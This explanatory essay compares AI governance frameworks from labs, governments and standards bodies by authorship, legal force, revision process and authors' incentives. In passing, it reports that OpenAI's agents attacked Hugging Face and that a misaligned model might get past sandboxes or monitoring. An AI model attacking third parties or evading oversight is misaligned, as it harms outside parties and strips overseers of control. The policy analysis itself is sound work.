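# AI governance frameworks written by AI companies, governments and standards bodies, compared as practical guidance

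## The three kinds of framework and the two audiences they address

An AI governance framework is a published document that sets out how an organisation should identify, reduce and oversee the risks of artificial intelligence. AI companies, governments and standards bodies all write them. Some are short sets of recommendations, while the European Union's is a statute of 113 articles. They share much of their vocabulary (risk assessment, testing, human oversight, monitoring), which makes them look more interchangeable than they are. A company that trains a large AI model and a bank that wants to use that model in customer service face different decisions, so a document that helps one may be nearly useless to the other.

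### Who writes them

A lab-authored framework is one that a single AI developer writes and controls. Two of the best known come from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Both are frontier safety frameworks, policies that link dangerous capabilities of a developer's most advanced models to required safeguards. They do this through capability thresholds, which are stated levels of ability that trigger further safeguards or a halt. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks three kinds of capability in its own models (biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and the ability to speed up AI research itself) and ties safeguards to how far each has advanced. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in its ninth version since September 2023, covers similar dangers, and in it the company also promises regular public reports on them.

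Government frameworks range from voluntary guidance to binding law. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 as voluntary guidance for any organisation that designs, builds or uses AI. The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, is a binding law with stricter duties for riskier uses and separate duties for suppliers of general-purpose models. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) issues voluntary guidance on narrower subjects. Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) covers AI agents, which are systems that plan and act over several steps to reach a goal that a user has set.

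A multi-stakeholder framework is one that several kinds of party write together under shared rules. The main example is ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in December 2023. This management system standard sets requirements for an organisation's processes for handling AI, and an outside auditor can certify that the organisation meets them.

Authorship is often mixed. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, shows developers of general-purpose models how to meet their duties under the AI Act. The European Commission's AI Office ran the process, and independent experts wrote the code with comments from close to a thousand participants, including companies, academics and civil society groups. It is therefore a multi-stakeholder text that a public authority initiated. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI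 founded in 2023, is a different kind of hybrid. OpenAI names it, alongside academics and the US government, as a source of feedback on which dangers to track. Its members are all AI companies, so its publications are closer to lab-authored guidance than to an ISO standard.

Frameworks also borrow from one another, which makes the three kinds harder to separate. Singapore's IMDA revised its agent framework after feedback from more than 60 companies and included case studies from Google, Tencent, PwC and Workday, among others. The framework's description of an agent's components draws partly on *Building Effective Agents*, an engineering guide by Anthropic. The labs borrow from each other too. OpenAI says Meta's framework informed its criteria for choosing which dangers to address, and notes that its own internal reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's. The most workable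 way to classify a framework is therefore by who can change its wording. By that rule, IMDA's is a government framework, regardless of how much of it companies supplied.

### Developers and deployers

AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, records author and addressee separately. Its entry for Anthropic's policy lists a private company as the body that enacted it and the private sector as the main addressee. The author field is useful, but the addressee field is too broad to help readers looking for instructions, because "the private sector" includes both Anthropic and every business that buys its models.

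A developer is an organisation that trains an AI model. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work or products, usually one built on a model that another company trained. They differ mainly in what they control. A developer decides what goes into training, which dangerous abilities to test for, how to guard the model's weights (the numerical values that make it work) against theft, and whether to release the model. A deployer controls none of this, but it chooses the system's task, the data and tools the system may access, which actions need a person's approval, and what happens after a mistake.

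OpenAI and Anthropic wrote their frameworks around the developer's decisions. IMDA wrote its framework for deployers, including organisations that develop agents in-house as well as those that buy them ready-made. A firm that assembles an agent around another company's model, without training one itself, is still a deployer. The EU AI Act uses the term "provider" for whoever puts an AI system or model on the market under its own name, so a start-up that sells a hiring tool built on an OpenAI model is a provider without being a developer. NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 address both developers and deployers, but their guidance stays general.

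One organisation can also belong to both audiences. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes an "internal deployment" stage, between research and public release, in which the company's employees use new models for practical work. At that stage OpenAI has a deployer's problems as well as a developer's, and it monitors every internal deployment that gives a model access to tools.

### A company's policy for itself and its advice to customers

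People use "lab-authored guidance" for documents that have little in common except that AI labs wrote them. The requirements in the Preparedness Framework almost always apply to OpenAI itself. A hospital that buys an AI scheduling assistant could learn something about its supplier from the framework, but would find no instructions for its own staff. *Building Effective Agents*, by contrast, advises people who build on models and commits Anthropic to nothing.

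Usage policies contain a developer's rules for its customers, who accept them as a condition of access. Anthropic keeps its Usage Policy separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it reserves for catastrophic risks. Developers can move a risk from one kind of policy to another. OpenAI removed the risk of AI persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* assigns that risk to the Model Spec (the company's description of how its models should behave), to investigations of misuse, and to limits on the use of its tools for political campaigning or lobbying. Part of the responsibility for managing it thus moved from a policy about OpenAI's own releases to a rule for its customers. Someone who read only the framework could miss that OpenAI still addresses the risk elsewhere.

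Anthropic also addresses its policy to other developers. On the page that lists the policy's versions, Anthropic (2026) says the original goal was to offer an example that others might draw on for their own policies. The current version has a table with Anthropic's own plans in one column and recommendations for the whole industry in the next, which the company cannot commit to following alone. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while the rest went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Critics objected to the change. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, called the February 2026 version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", though he acknowledged that the regular reports and the points at which the board or others could block a decision had some value. A developer looking for a model to copy would need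 to read the two columns separately, because Anthropic has promised to do only what is in its own.

### Degrees of legal force

Voluntary frameworks are the least binding. Anthropic (2026) calls its own policy "voluntary", and anyone who departs from such a framework risks embarrassment more than a penalty. A certifiable standard adds an outside check. An auditor examines the organisation against ISO/IEC 42001 and issues a certificate that customers can demand, although the certificate covers the organisation's processes and not the safety of any particular AI system.

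Other texts are optional but carry a legal advantage. A developer that signs and follows the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice can rely on it to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act. The Act gives a stronger advantage to harmonised standards, which are European standards that the Commission requests and cites in the EU's Official Journal. An organisation that follows one gains a presumption of conformity, meaning that regulators assume it meets the duties the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. The United States usually uses safe harbours, which shield an organisation from some liability if it follows a named framework. The strictest texts impose binding duties, and the most serious breaches of the AI Act can bring a company fines of up to 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

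| Framework | Who controls the wording | Main reader | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparedness Framework | OpenAI | OpenAI itself | Voluntary |
| Responsible Scaling Policy | Anthropic | Anthropic itself, then other developers | Voluntary |
| Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI | IMDA | Deployers | Voluntary |
| AI Risk Management Framework | NIST | Developers and deployers | Voluntary, with a legal advantage in some US states |
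| ISO/IEC 42001 | Standards bodies | Developers and deployers | Certifiable |
| General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Independent experts, under the EU AI Office | Developers | Optional, with a legal advantage |
| AI Act | EU legislators | Developers and deployers | Binding |

A document's place in the last column is less stable than it appears in the table. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so the state can enforce what a company wrote in its own framework. OpenAI responded in May 2026 by publishing a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026), which explains how the company's practices match the Californian law and the EU code. The company's Preparedness Framework remained the foundation and kept the practices that go beyond legal requirements. Anthropic also addresses the Californian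 definitions in separate compliance documents. For a reader who wants to know these companies' legal obligations, the compliance documents are probably a more useful starting point than the better-known policies.

Practices also move along the range. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes how this happened recently with embedded evaluators, who are outside reviewers with access like an employee's. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic committed to the practice on its own. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary text, then advocated similar steps for the industry, and by November Amodei was proposing embedded evaluators as one of five principles for legislation.

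### A test of practical guidance

Legal force is a poor guide to usefulness, because many statutes are vague and a voluntary policy can specify exact dates. A better test is whether the text states who must do what, when, to what standard, and with what evidence. Somebody could act on a sentence that passes this test, and somebody else could check afterwards that they had, though the action itself may not be wise.

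Anthropic's policy makes a precise commitment: "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months." The sentence specifies the actor, the action and the deadline. Anthropic's chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer must approve each report. The policy also lists the contents: the threats considered, the evidence about each model, the safeguards in place, and the company's reasons for thinking that the benefits justify the risks. Outsiders can confirm publication by looking for the report itself, such as Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August.

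The standard is open to interpretation, since a list of contents cannot guarantee sound reasoning. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows how much room this leaves for disagreement. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, saw a private version of the report and other unpublished data. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The precise sentence led to a document that outsiders could dispute, which is very useful, but it did not settle whether the models had crossed the threshold.

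One vague sentence is OpenAI's promise not to deploy its most capable models until it has built safeguards to "sufficiently minimize the associated risks of severe harm". It meets much of the test. OpenAI must build the safeguards before deployment, and it counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures people in the thousands, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. But OpenAI doesn't define "sufficiently" with a probability or a tolerable rate of failure. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decision, so in effect the standard is whatever those people accept. Another developer that copied the sentence would have to decide for itself what counts as sufficient.

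The gap was wider at the upper threshold, which OpenAI calls Critical. The 2025 text commits the company to halt further development at that point, for all three kinds of capability, until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The required action is clear, but the standard was unwritten, and the post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* complained at the time that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response. By November 2026, OpenAI had released a Critical-rated model to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. OpenAI had presumably judged its safeguards adequate by then, but nobody outside the company could check that judgement from the 2025 text alone. It may have written down a standard in the meantime, since Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness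 Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* had reported in August that a rewrite was under way.

Anthropic makes a reasonable case for vagueness, arguing that AI is changing too fast for anyone to specify in detail beforehand which tests will show that a model is dangerous or which safeguards will suffice. Its industry recommendations therefore call for a "strong argument" that a model is safe, though the company concedes that developers' ideas of a good argument may differ greatly. The case for vagueness is strongest for dangers that nobody has yet learned to measure, and weaker where a comparison is available, as one of Anthropic's own goals shows. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records a goal of building, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for finding ways around the company's chemical and biological weapons filters that would at least match the combined efforts of everyone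 in its public bug bounty. The evidence was to be a report comparing the two sets of findings. Anthropic declared the goal complete in October 2026, judging its own work but against a standard it had published beforehand.

Precise rules also have drawbacks. An early version of the Responsible Scaling Policy required Anthropic to test its models' capabilities every three months, and in its 2024 review the company reported finishing one round three days late. The lapse would not have been visible under a vaguer rule. Anthropic then lengthened the interval to six months, saying that the shorter one risked rushed and lower-quality testing.

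## How each kind of framework is drafted and revised

Anthropic could lengthen its own testing interval because nobody outside the company votes on the wording of its policy. A country that wants to change a paragraph of ISO/IEC 42001 has to persuade most of the other countries on the committee. Even so, the dates offer less evidence than one might expect that labs revise their guidance quickly and public bodies slowly.

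### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI released *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, the first public version, on 18 December 2023. A Preparedness team inside the company maintained it and regularly sent the Safety Advisory Group reports with recommended changes. Version 2 followed on 15 April 2025.

In an appendix to version 2, OpenAI describes how later changes to the framework should happen. Like decisions on safeguards, they go from the Safety Advisory Group to the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. That person also appoints the group's members and chair, and can act without waiting for the group, though the board can reverse a decision. OpenAI promises to review the framework at least once a year, but a review need not produce a new text.

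The procedure has no stage for public comment. OpenAI thanks external researchers and industry peers in its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), but doesn't name them or say what they changed. Readers can trace very little external influence on the framework beyond what OpenAI borrowed from Anthropic and Meta.

Version 2 of OpenAI's framework lists twelve changes, some explained at much greater length than others. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological dangers from the tracked categories to a new group of "Research Categories", and gives a paragraph of reasons: much of the relevant information is classified, fissile material is hard to get, and nobody can study the risk fully outside a classified setting. It gives safety drills one line, saying that it is shifting its attention to continuous red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail). OpenAI also dropped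 the "low" and "medium" risk levels, saying they had played no part in its work. The list covers only what the company considers key changes, so anyone who wants all of them has to compare the two versions.

The post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* compared the new version with the old one and noted that it had appeared right before OpenAI released its o3 model. This left critics almost no time to object to the rules before a major release under them. The press concentrated on persuasion. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI's own explanation was narrower. It said that persuasion did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm and that many of the remedies lay with society as a whole. OpenAI returned to the subject in May 2026, when it published its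 Frontier Governance Framework and included harmful manipulation, one of the four risks that the EU code requires developers to assess.

Judging by what OpenAI has published, its Astra model reached the Critical level in cybersecurity before the company updated its Preparedness Framework. In version 2, OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached that level. On 7 August 2026, it concluded that Astra might have done so. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it said that it would "evolve" the framework and intended to involve external organisations. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, and its link to the framework still led to the announcement of April 2025. Of the nine posts on the company's news page, OpenAI's *Safety*, dated between 7 October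 and 9 November, one announces an updated Model Spec, but none announces a new Preparedness Framework.

OpenAI changed its practice much faster than its written framework. After an incident in which its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI began to require monitoring of all reinforcement learning (training by reward) and all evaluations that give tools to models of a certain capability. After 7 August it extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. These are rules in practice, and they are far more specific than most of version 2. But OpenAI announced them in a blog post, so they have no version number and no entry in the change log. Another developer that copied the framework in September 2026 would have missed them.

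### NIST's drafts and workshops

The US Congress asked NIST for a risk management framework in a law that took effect in January 2021. NIST issued a request for information that July, held a workshop in October and published a concept paper in December. It released full drafts in March and August 2022, invited written comments on both, and held two more workshops. It published the final text on 26 January 2023. NIST counted about 400 sets of formal comments from more than 240 organisations. Anyone could comment, and NIST's staff decided what to use.

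NIST's March 2022 draft sorted the qualities of trustworthy AI into three classes: technical characteristics, socio-technical characteristics and guiding principles. The August draft replaced the classes with a single list of seven characteristics, including safety, privacy and the management of bias, and the final text keeps a version of that list. It is difficult to link such a change to any particular comment, but readers can compare the text before and after it. OpenAI's process allows that comparison only once the new version is in force.

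NIST has been slower to revise its framework. It planned a formal review with outside input no later than 2028 and undertook to record every change in a version table. Its main addition since then has been a companion document on generative AI, published in July 2024, which did not change the original wording. An open drafting process also does not protect a text from politics afterwards. Organisations commented on the framework in 2021 and 2022, but they had no vote when the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that NIST remove its references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

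### Singapore's four months

Singapore published its framework for agentic AI before consulting the public on it. Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, announced it at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 22 January 2026, according to her ministry's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026). IMDA had built it on a general AI framework from 2020. The text was open for comment from the start, and the law firm Bird & Bird told clients in *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* that they could send in feedback and case studies of good practice. Version 1.5 appeared on 20 May, 118 days after the launch.

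IMDA lists the main changes that followed from companies' feedback. Several of them affect what a deployer would do:

- When it assesses a planned use of agents, an organisation should now also consider how complex the system is and whether it relies on third-party products.
- To guard against automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily), it can track how often human reviewers override the agent and how long they take to respond.
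- IMDA's account of who is responsible for what now separates the companies that provide a platform from those that build systems or apps.
- New advice on choosing controls distinguishes those built into a system's structure or rules from those that rely on instructions in a prompt.
- New recommendations on managing changes address small alterations that could have an outsized effect, a danger that grows as systems become more complex.

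IMDA also added a discussion of the risks that arise when several agents interact, and of what happens to a business when its staff lose the skills an agent has taken over. Much of the remaining new material is case studies, including one by IMDA itself that applies the framework to OpenClaw, an open-source agent.

This log is shorter than OpenAI's and gives fewer reasons. It does not show who asked for a change or which requests IMDA turned down. IMDA does name its contributors: eight government agencies and about sixty organisations listed under "Industry", including Google, Microsoft, Mastercard and the Singaporean bank DBS. The list includes no trade unions or consumer associations. Such groups could presumably have responded, since the invitation was public, but most respondents sell agents, buy them or advise on them. Deployers can expect the result to be practical, but it is less likely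 to reflect the concerns of customers whom an agent has treated badly.

IMDA changed the document again on 5 June, adding a case study from the pharmaceutical company MSD. It updated the date on the cover but kept the version number at 1.5, and the list of changes does not separate the June addition from the May ones. The edit was minor, but a company that cites "version 1.5" in its own procedures could mean either of two texts, so it would do better to cite the date.

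### National votes behind ISO/IEC 42001

SC 42, a joint subcommittee of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), wrote ISO/IEC 42001. The subcommittee's members are national standards bodies, such as BSI for the United Kingdom and ANSI for the United States. A company or charity that wants to influence the text normally joins its national body's committee, which agrees on a national position and sends experts to the international meetings. Some international organisations have liaison status, which lets them comment but not vote.

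A standard goes through the following stages:

1. A national body or committee proposes the project, and the members vote on whether to start.
2. A working group of experts writes a draft.
3. The subcommittee's members comment on successive committee drafts until they are close to agreement.
4. All national bodies receive an enquiry draft and have twelve weeks to vote and comment. Many of them also open the draft to the public in their own country.
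5. If the text has changed in substance, the members vote on a final draft over eight weeks, and can only accept or reject it.

To pass either of the last two votes, a draft needs the support of at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote, and no more than a quarter of all the votes cast can be against it. Abstentions do not count. If thirty participating members voted, for example, eight votes against would stop a draft that the other twenty-two supported. Because a minority can block a draft, the drafters have good reason to settle objections before the ballot, often by choosing more general wording.

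ISO says a standard usually takes about three years from proposal to publication. It reviews each standard at least every five years, so ISO/IEC 42001 is due for review by 2028. A full revision goes through the ballots again. The national bodies see each other's comments and the committee's answers to them, but the public generally does not, and ISO charges for the finished text. The process is therefore open mainly to organisations that can afford to take part. The slow pace does help deployers, because a company that spends a year preparing for certification can be reasonably sure that the requirements will not change before its audit.

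### JTC 21 and the late European standards

The AI Act depends on harmonised standards to turn its general duties into detailed requirements. In May 2023 the European Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write these standards by the end of April 2025. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, set up in 2021, took on the work and missed the deadline.

JTC 21's task was difficult partly because it could not simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001. That standard helps an organisation manage risks to its own objectives, while the EU AI Act is concerned with the health, safety and fundamental rights of other people. JTC 21 therefore had to write much new text on subjects where experts disagreed, and get it through national ballots. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC took the exceptional step of letting a small drafting group finish the six most delayed drafts and letting standards that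 passed their enquiry vote be published without a separate final vote. They hoped to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. The EU has since postponed the high-risk duties that the standards were supposed to explain.

These measures saved time by removing a point at which national bodies could object, so it matters more who does the drafting. In *Bias baked in* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that studies lobbying, counted 143 members of JTC 21. About 55 per cent represented companies or consultancies, and about 9 per cent came from civil society. Microsoft, IBM, Amazon and Google each had more than one person on the committee.

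The count is a useful measure of presence but not of voting power. National bodies cast the votes, so four people from one company do not have four votes. Grouping consultants with companies is also debatable, since some of them work for public clients. The system is formally open to all interests through the national delegations, as CEN and CENELEC say, but most of a standard's content comes from the people who attend the drafting meetings. The headcount probably understates the imbalance at those meetings, because a large company can pay someone to attend every one for years. The standards bodies do not pay experts for their time, and some national bodies charge for membership. For a charity with one AI policy specialist or a start-up with ten employees, taking part uses a large share of one person's working week. The EU funds a few organisations to represent consumers, workers, environmental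 interests and small firms. They can comment on drafts and attend meetings, but they cannot vote.

### The EU Code of Practice

The Commission chose a quicker method for general-purpose models. Its AI Office opened the drafting of the Code of Practice with an online meeting on 30 September 2024 and divided the participants into four working groups. One group covered transparency and copyright, and the other three covered how to assess the most serious risks, how to reduce them by technical means, and how a company should govern them. Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs, many of them academics, wrote the text. They published drafts in November, December and March, and took written comments on each. The final version came out on 10 July 2025, just over nine months after the opening meeting and about ten weeks after the legal deadline of 2 May.

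The chairs decided which comments to accept, without a vote on the wording, and the Commission and the member states later assessed whether the finished code was adequate. Leaving these decisions to the chairs is the main reason close to a thousand participants could produce a text in less than a year, but it also made influence depend on access to the chairs. Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl argued in April 2025 that the large model developers had privileged access, because they had their own workshops with the chairs, while civil society groups were often limited to written comments and to voting for questions in an online tool during large meetings. There is a case for the workshops, since the developers would have to carry out the measures and knew what was feasible, but it would have been stronger if groups that speak for affected parties had been given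 equivalent meetings.

The developers' extra access did not get all of them what they wanted. The comment period for the first draft was two weeks, which is short even for a firm with a legal department, but companies' loudest objections were to the content. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

### Are labs faster than public bodies?

Singapore revised its framework in four months, while OpenAI took sixteen months to replace its beta with version 2. By 9 November 2026, OpenAI's version 2 was almost nineteen months old and apparently had no successor. Anthropic has revised its framework more often than OpenAI, with nine versions since September 2023, including a complete rewrite in 2026, at an average interval of less than five months.

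The comparison somewhat favors Singapore, because the four months exclude the time IMDA spent on the first version, and adding case studies to voluntary guidance is easier than deciding when a company must stop training a model. NIST's eighteen months and the EU code's nine are better measures of how long a public body needs to write something new in public.

How long a framework takes to draft seems to depend more on how many parties can block the text than on how many take part. JTC 21 was far smaller than the group that commented on the EU code, yet it took far longer. IMDA, NIST and the code's chairs all listened to many people and then decided for themselves, whereas ISO and JTC 21 need the agreement of national bodies. OpenAI was delayed even though its chief executive can approve a change alone, so the delay more likely comes from the difficulty of the subject or the company's priorities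 than from its procedure.

| Framework | Time taken | Openness | Ease of revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparedness Framework | 16 months from beta to version 2 | No public comment stage; changes logged, outside advisers mostly unnamed | Easy: the chief executive decides |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | 18 months from request for information to version 1.0 | Anyone could comment on the drafts | Moderate: NIST decides, with a formal review planned by 2028 |
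| Singapore's agentic framework | 4 months from launch to version 1.5 | Public call for feedback after launch; contributors named | Easy: IMDA decides |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | About 3 years is usual for an ISO standard | Through national bodies; comments mostly private | Hard: national ballots |
| JTC 21 standards | Requested in May 2023; main standards planned for the end of 2026 | Through national bodies; high cost in time | Hard: national ballots, with one stage removed in 2025 |
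| EU Code of Practice | Just over 9 months | Close to 1,000 participants; developers had separate workshops | Moderate: no ballot on the wording, but official assessment afterwards |

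## What each author stands to gain or lose, and how it shows in the text

Whoever controls a framework's wording can shape it to suit themselves. That alone proves little, because a cynical company and a conscientious one could publish many of the same promises. It is more informative to work out what wording to expect given an author's interests, then look for it in the text.

### Why AI companies publish safety frameworks

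AI companies have a commercial reason to look careful, because businesses and governments hesitate to buy from a supplier they distrust and some researchers won't work for one. If sales were an important motive, one would expect a framework to reassure readers about the product as well as warn them about it. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does some of this. It introduces each of the three capabilities it tracks with a benefit, so biological skill appears first as a source of "discoveries and cures" and only then as a help to weapon-makers. In the list of changes, OpenAI adds that reducing risk generally does not require reducing capability. The security appendix mentions SOC 2, a security audit report for software suppliers, and FedRAMP, the US government's approval scheme for cloud services. Both include sensible protections against theft, but customers also often ask about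 them before signing a contract.

Authors who want a good reputation are likely to use noble language, which is easy to find but hard to interpret. In the 2023 beta of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI wrote that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". Version 2 omits the phrase. The sentence never required anyone to do anything, so removing it changed the tone more than the rules, though some readers may see it as a sign that the company is becoming more commercial.

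Companies may also write rules for themselves to persuade governments that voluntary measures are enough, but Anthropic's policy contains the reverse claim. Anthropic writes that the best way to carry out its industry recommendations is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether the arguments are good enough. A large company can gain from regulation that smaller rivals cannot afford, but Anthropic asks in a footnote that regulators try to spare small developers unnecessary work. A developer whose own rules become the basis for a law will have less to change when the law takes effect, and signs that the labs want to shape the law are easier to find. Anthropic says that risk governance should be "exportable", and OpenAI has published its own legislative blueprint.

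The wish to avoid accidents is the motive most likely to serve the public, since a company that loses control of its own model is often among the first harmed. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) before large-scale internal use of a model that reaches the High threshold in cybersecurity. OpenAI explains that such a model might get past the company's sandboxes or monitoring, which would make every other risk harder to track. The framework sets no equivalent condition on internal use of models with High capability in biology or self-improvement. Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety policies, wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the attention to internal use was much better than the beta version's single sentence on alignment, though he found some of the proposed safeguards inadequate.

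### OpenAI's power to reject safety advice

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has only an advisory role, as we would expect if the company wanted to protect its launch dates. OpenAI is unusually frank about this, adding "for the avoidance of doubt" that the group cannot "filibuster". The chief executive or a designate is responsible for "accepting any residual risks", for deciding how much money and staff the work receives, and for choosing whether to reappoint the group's members, who serve one-year terms. A member who often objected to launches would therefore need to be reappointed by the person whose launches they had opposed.

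OpenAI promises to document the group's advice, and employees can ask for a summary of it. The company also promises to publish its reasoning for a major deployment, but it does not promise to disclose when leadership goes against the group, so outsiders might never learn of an override.

Control over resources has already led to a dispute. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, covered a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained. Whichever account is right, version 2 does not commit OpenAI to keeping a team of any particular size.

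Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) conclude in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, can override every safety recommendation. They also say that he co-leads the board committee that oversees him. That seems out of date, because OpenAI announced in September 2024 that the committee would become independent, with the computer scientist Zico Kolter as chair and without Altman. The framework still makes the committee's power optional, because it says only that the board "may" reverse a decision. When OpenAI restructured its business in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general strengthened the committee's power by securing its authority to halt a release even where the risk thresholds would permit it.

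OpenAI could reasonably defend the clause on the grounds that someone has to be accountable for a decision, and that if the committee could block a launch by failing to reach a conclusion, one slow member could stop it. The company could still require leadership to publish any decision to reject the group's advice, and leadership would keep its authority.

### OpenAI's clause on less careful competitors

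OpenAI may also lower its safeguards if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capabilities and without comparable protection. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and then judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to show that they are.

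The clause rests on marginal risk, the danger a company adds to what already exists. If anybody can download a model that explains how to make a pathogen, OpenAI prevents little harm by refusing to explain it. This argument is weaker where a second unguarded model would add to the danger, as it may if it is cheaper or easier to use than the first, or stays available after the first has gone.

A company afraid of losing customers to a laxer rival would want a clause like this, though it would presumably prefer one without conditions. Public acknowledgement is a real burden, since it invites questions from journalists and legislators. The duty to stay ahead of the rival is less demanding than it appears. If two developers adopt the clause and one relaxes its safeguards, the other can follow only part of the way, so they don't drag each other down without limit. But a third developer with no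 safeguards would let both fall almost to its level, provided they judged that the overall risk had not risen. Each company would assess its own compliance with the conditions.

A less-noticed passage in the framework may matter more. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether the safeguards for a launch are sufficient, it also considers "the baseline risk from other deployments", meaning other companies' models and any public evidence of how well they are protected. OpenAI does not attach the conditions on public acknowledgement or staying ahead to this routine assessment. As the text stands, OpenAI could accept weaker safeguards because a rival was careless, without announcing it. OpenAI might answer that the competitor clause governs every such adjustment, but it would help if the text said so.

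OpenAI does not appear to have invoked the clause in public, and its recent decisions have been cautious. It says its requirements slow releases and that it held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In August 2026, Free Press Journal reported that OpenAI had paused deployment-focused training for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned training run on hold. Both decisions came after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, when another accident might have done OpenAI more harm than a delay. They suggest that fear of accidents can outweigh fear of competitors, at least for a time.

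### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI. Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

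Anthropic reasoned that if one developer paused alone, the least careful developers could set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Some of the old pledge survives in an appendix on competitors. It concerns "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. Anthropic makes different promises for different circumstances:

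- If it has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty ends if Anthropic no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that all the competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can.
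- If one competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

None of these promises requires a delay in a close race where some competitors are careful and others are not, which may be the most likely case. That is also when a pause would hurt Anthropic most. Anthropic has revised the policy several times since, and version 3.4 of July 2026 still had an appendix on competitors.

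Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might withdraw key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. He conceded that readers could easily have thought the company was "binding ourselves to the mast". Critics can reply that Anthropic benefited from this impression. Customers, legislators and recruits had more than two years to think better of the company because of it, and Anthropic withdrew the promise before it could be tested. Karnofsky is right about what the earlier text permitted, but a pledge to pause matters most when competitors do not pause, and Anthropic no longer pledges to pause in that case.

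A company under commercial pressure could be expected to drop the pledge, but not to write some of the text around that change. If an argument about marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report, in addition to the two executives who usually approve it. The trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose some of Anthropic's directors. If Anthropic relies on such an argument because the risk across the industry is high, it must also explain how competitors affected its reasoning and what it did to encourage regulation. OpenAI's competitor clause has no special approval step.

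Anthropic's provisions for outside scrutiny are more mixed. It excludes reviewers with a financial interest in the company, but it chooses the reviewers itself, and a full external review is required only when a report both covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions. Anthropic does admit more about its conflict of interest than most framework authors do, writing that its safety goals "can be at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities".

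### Governments want an AI industry

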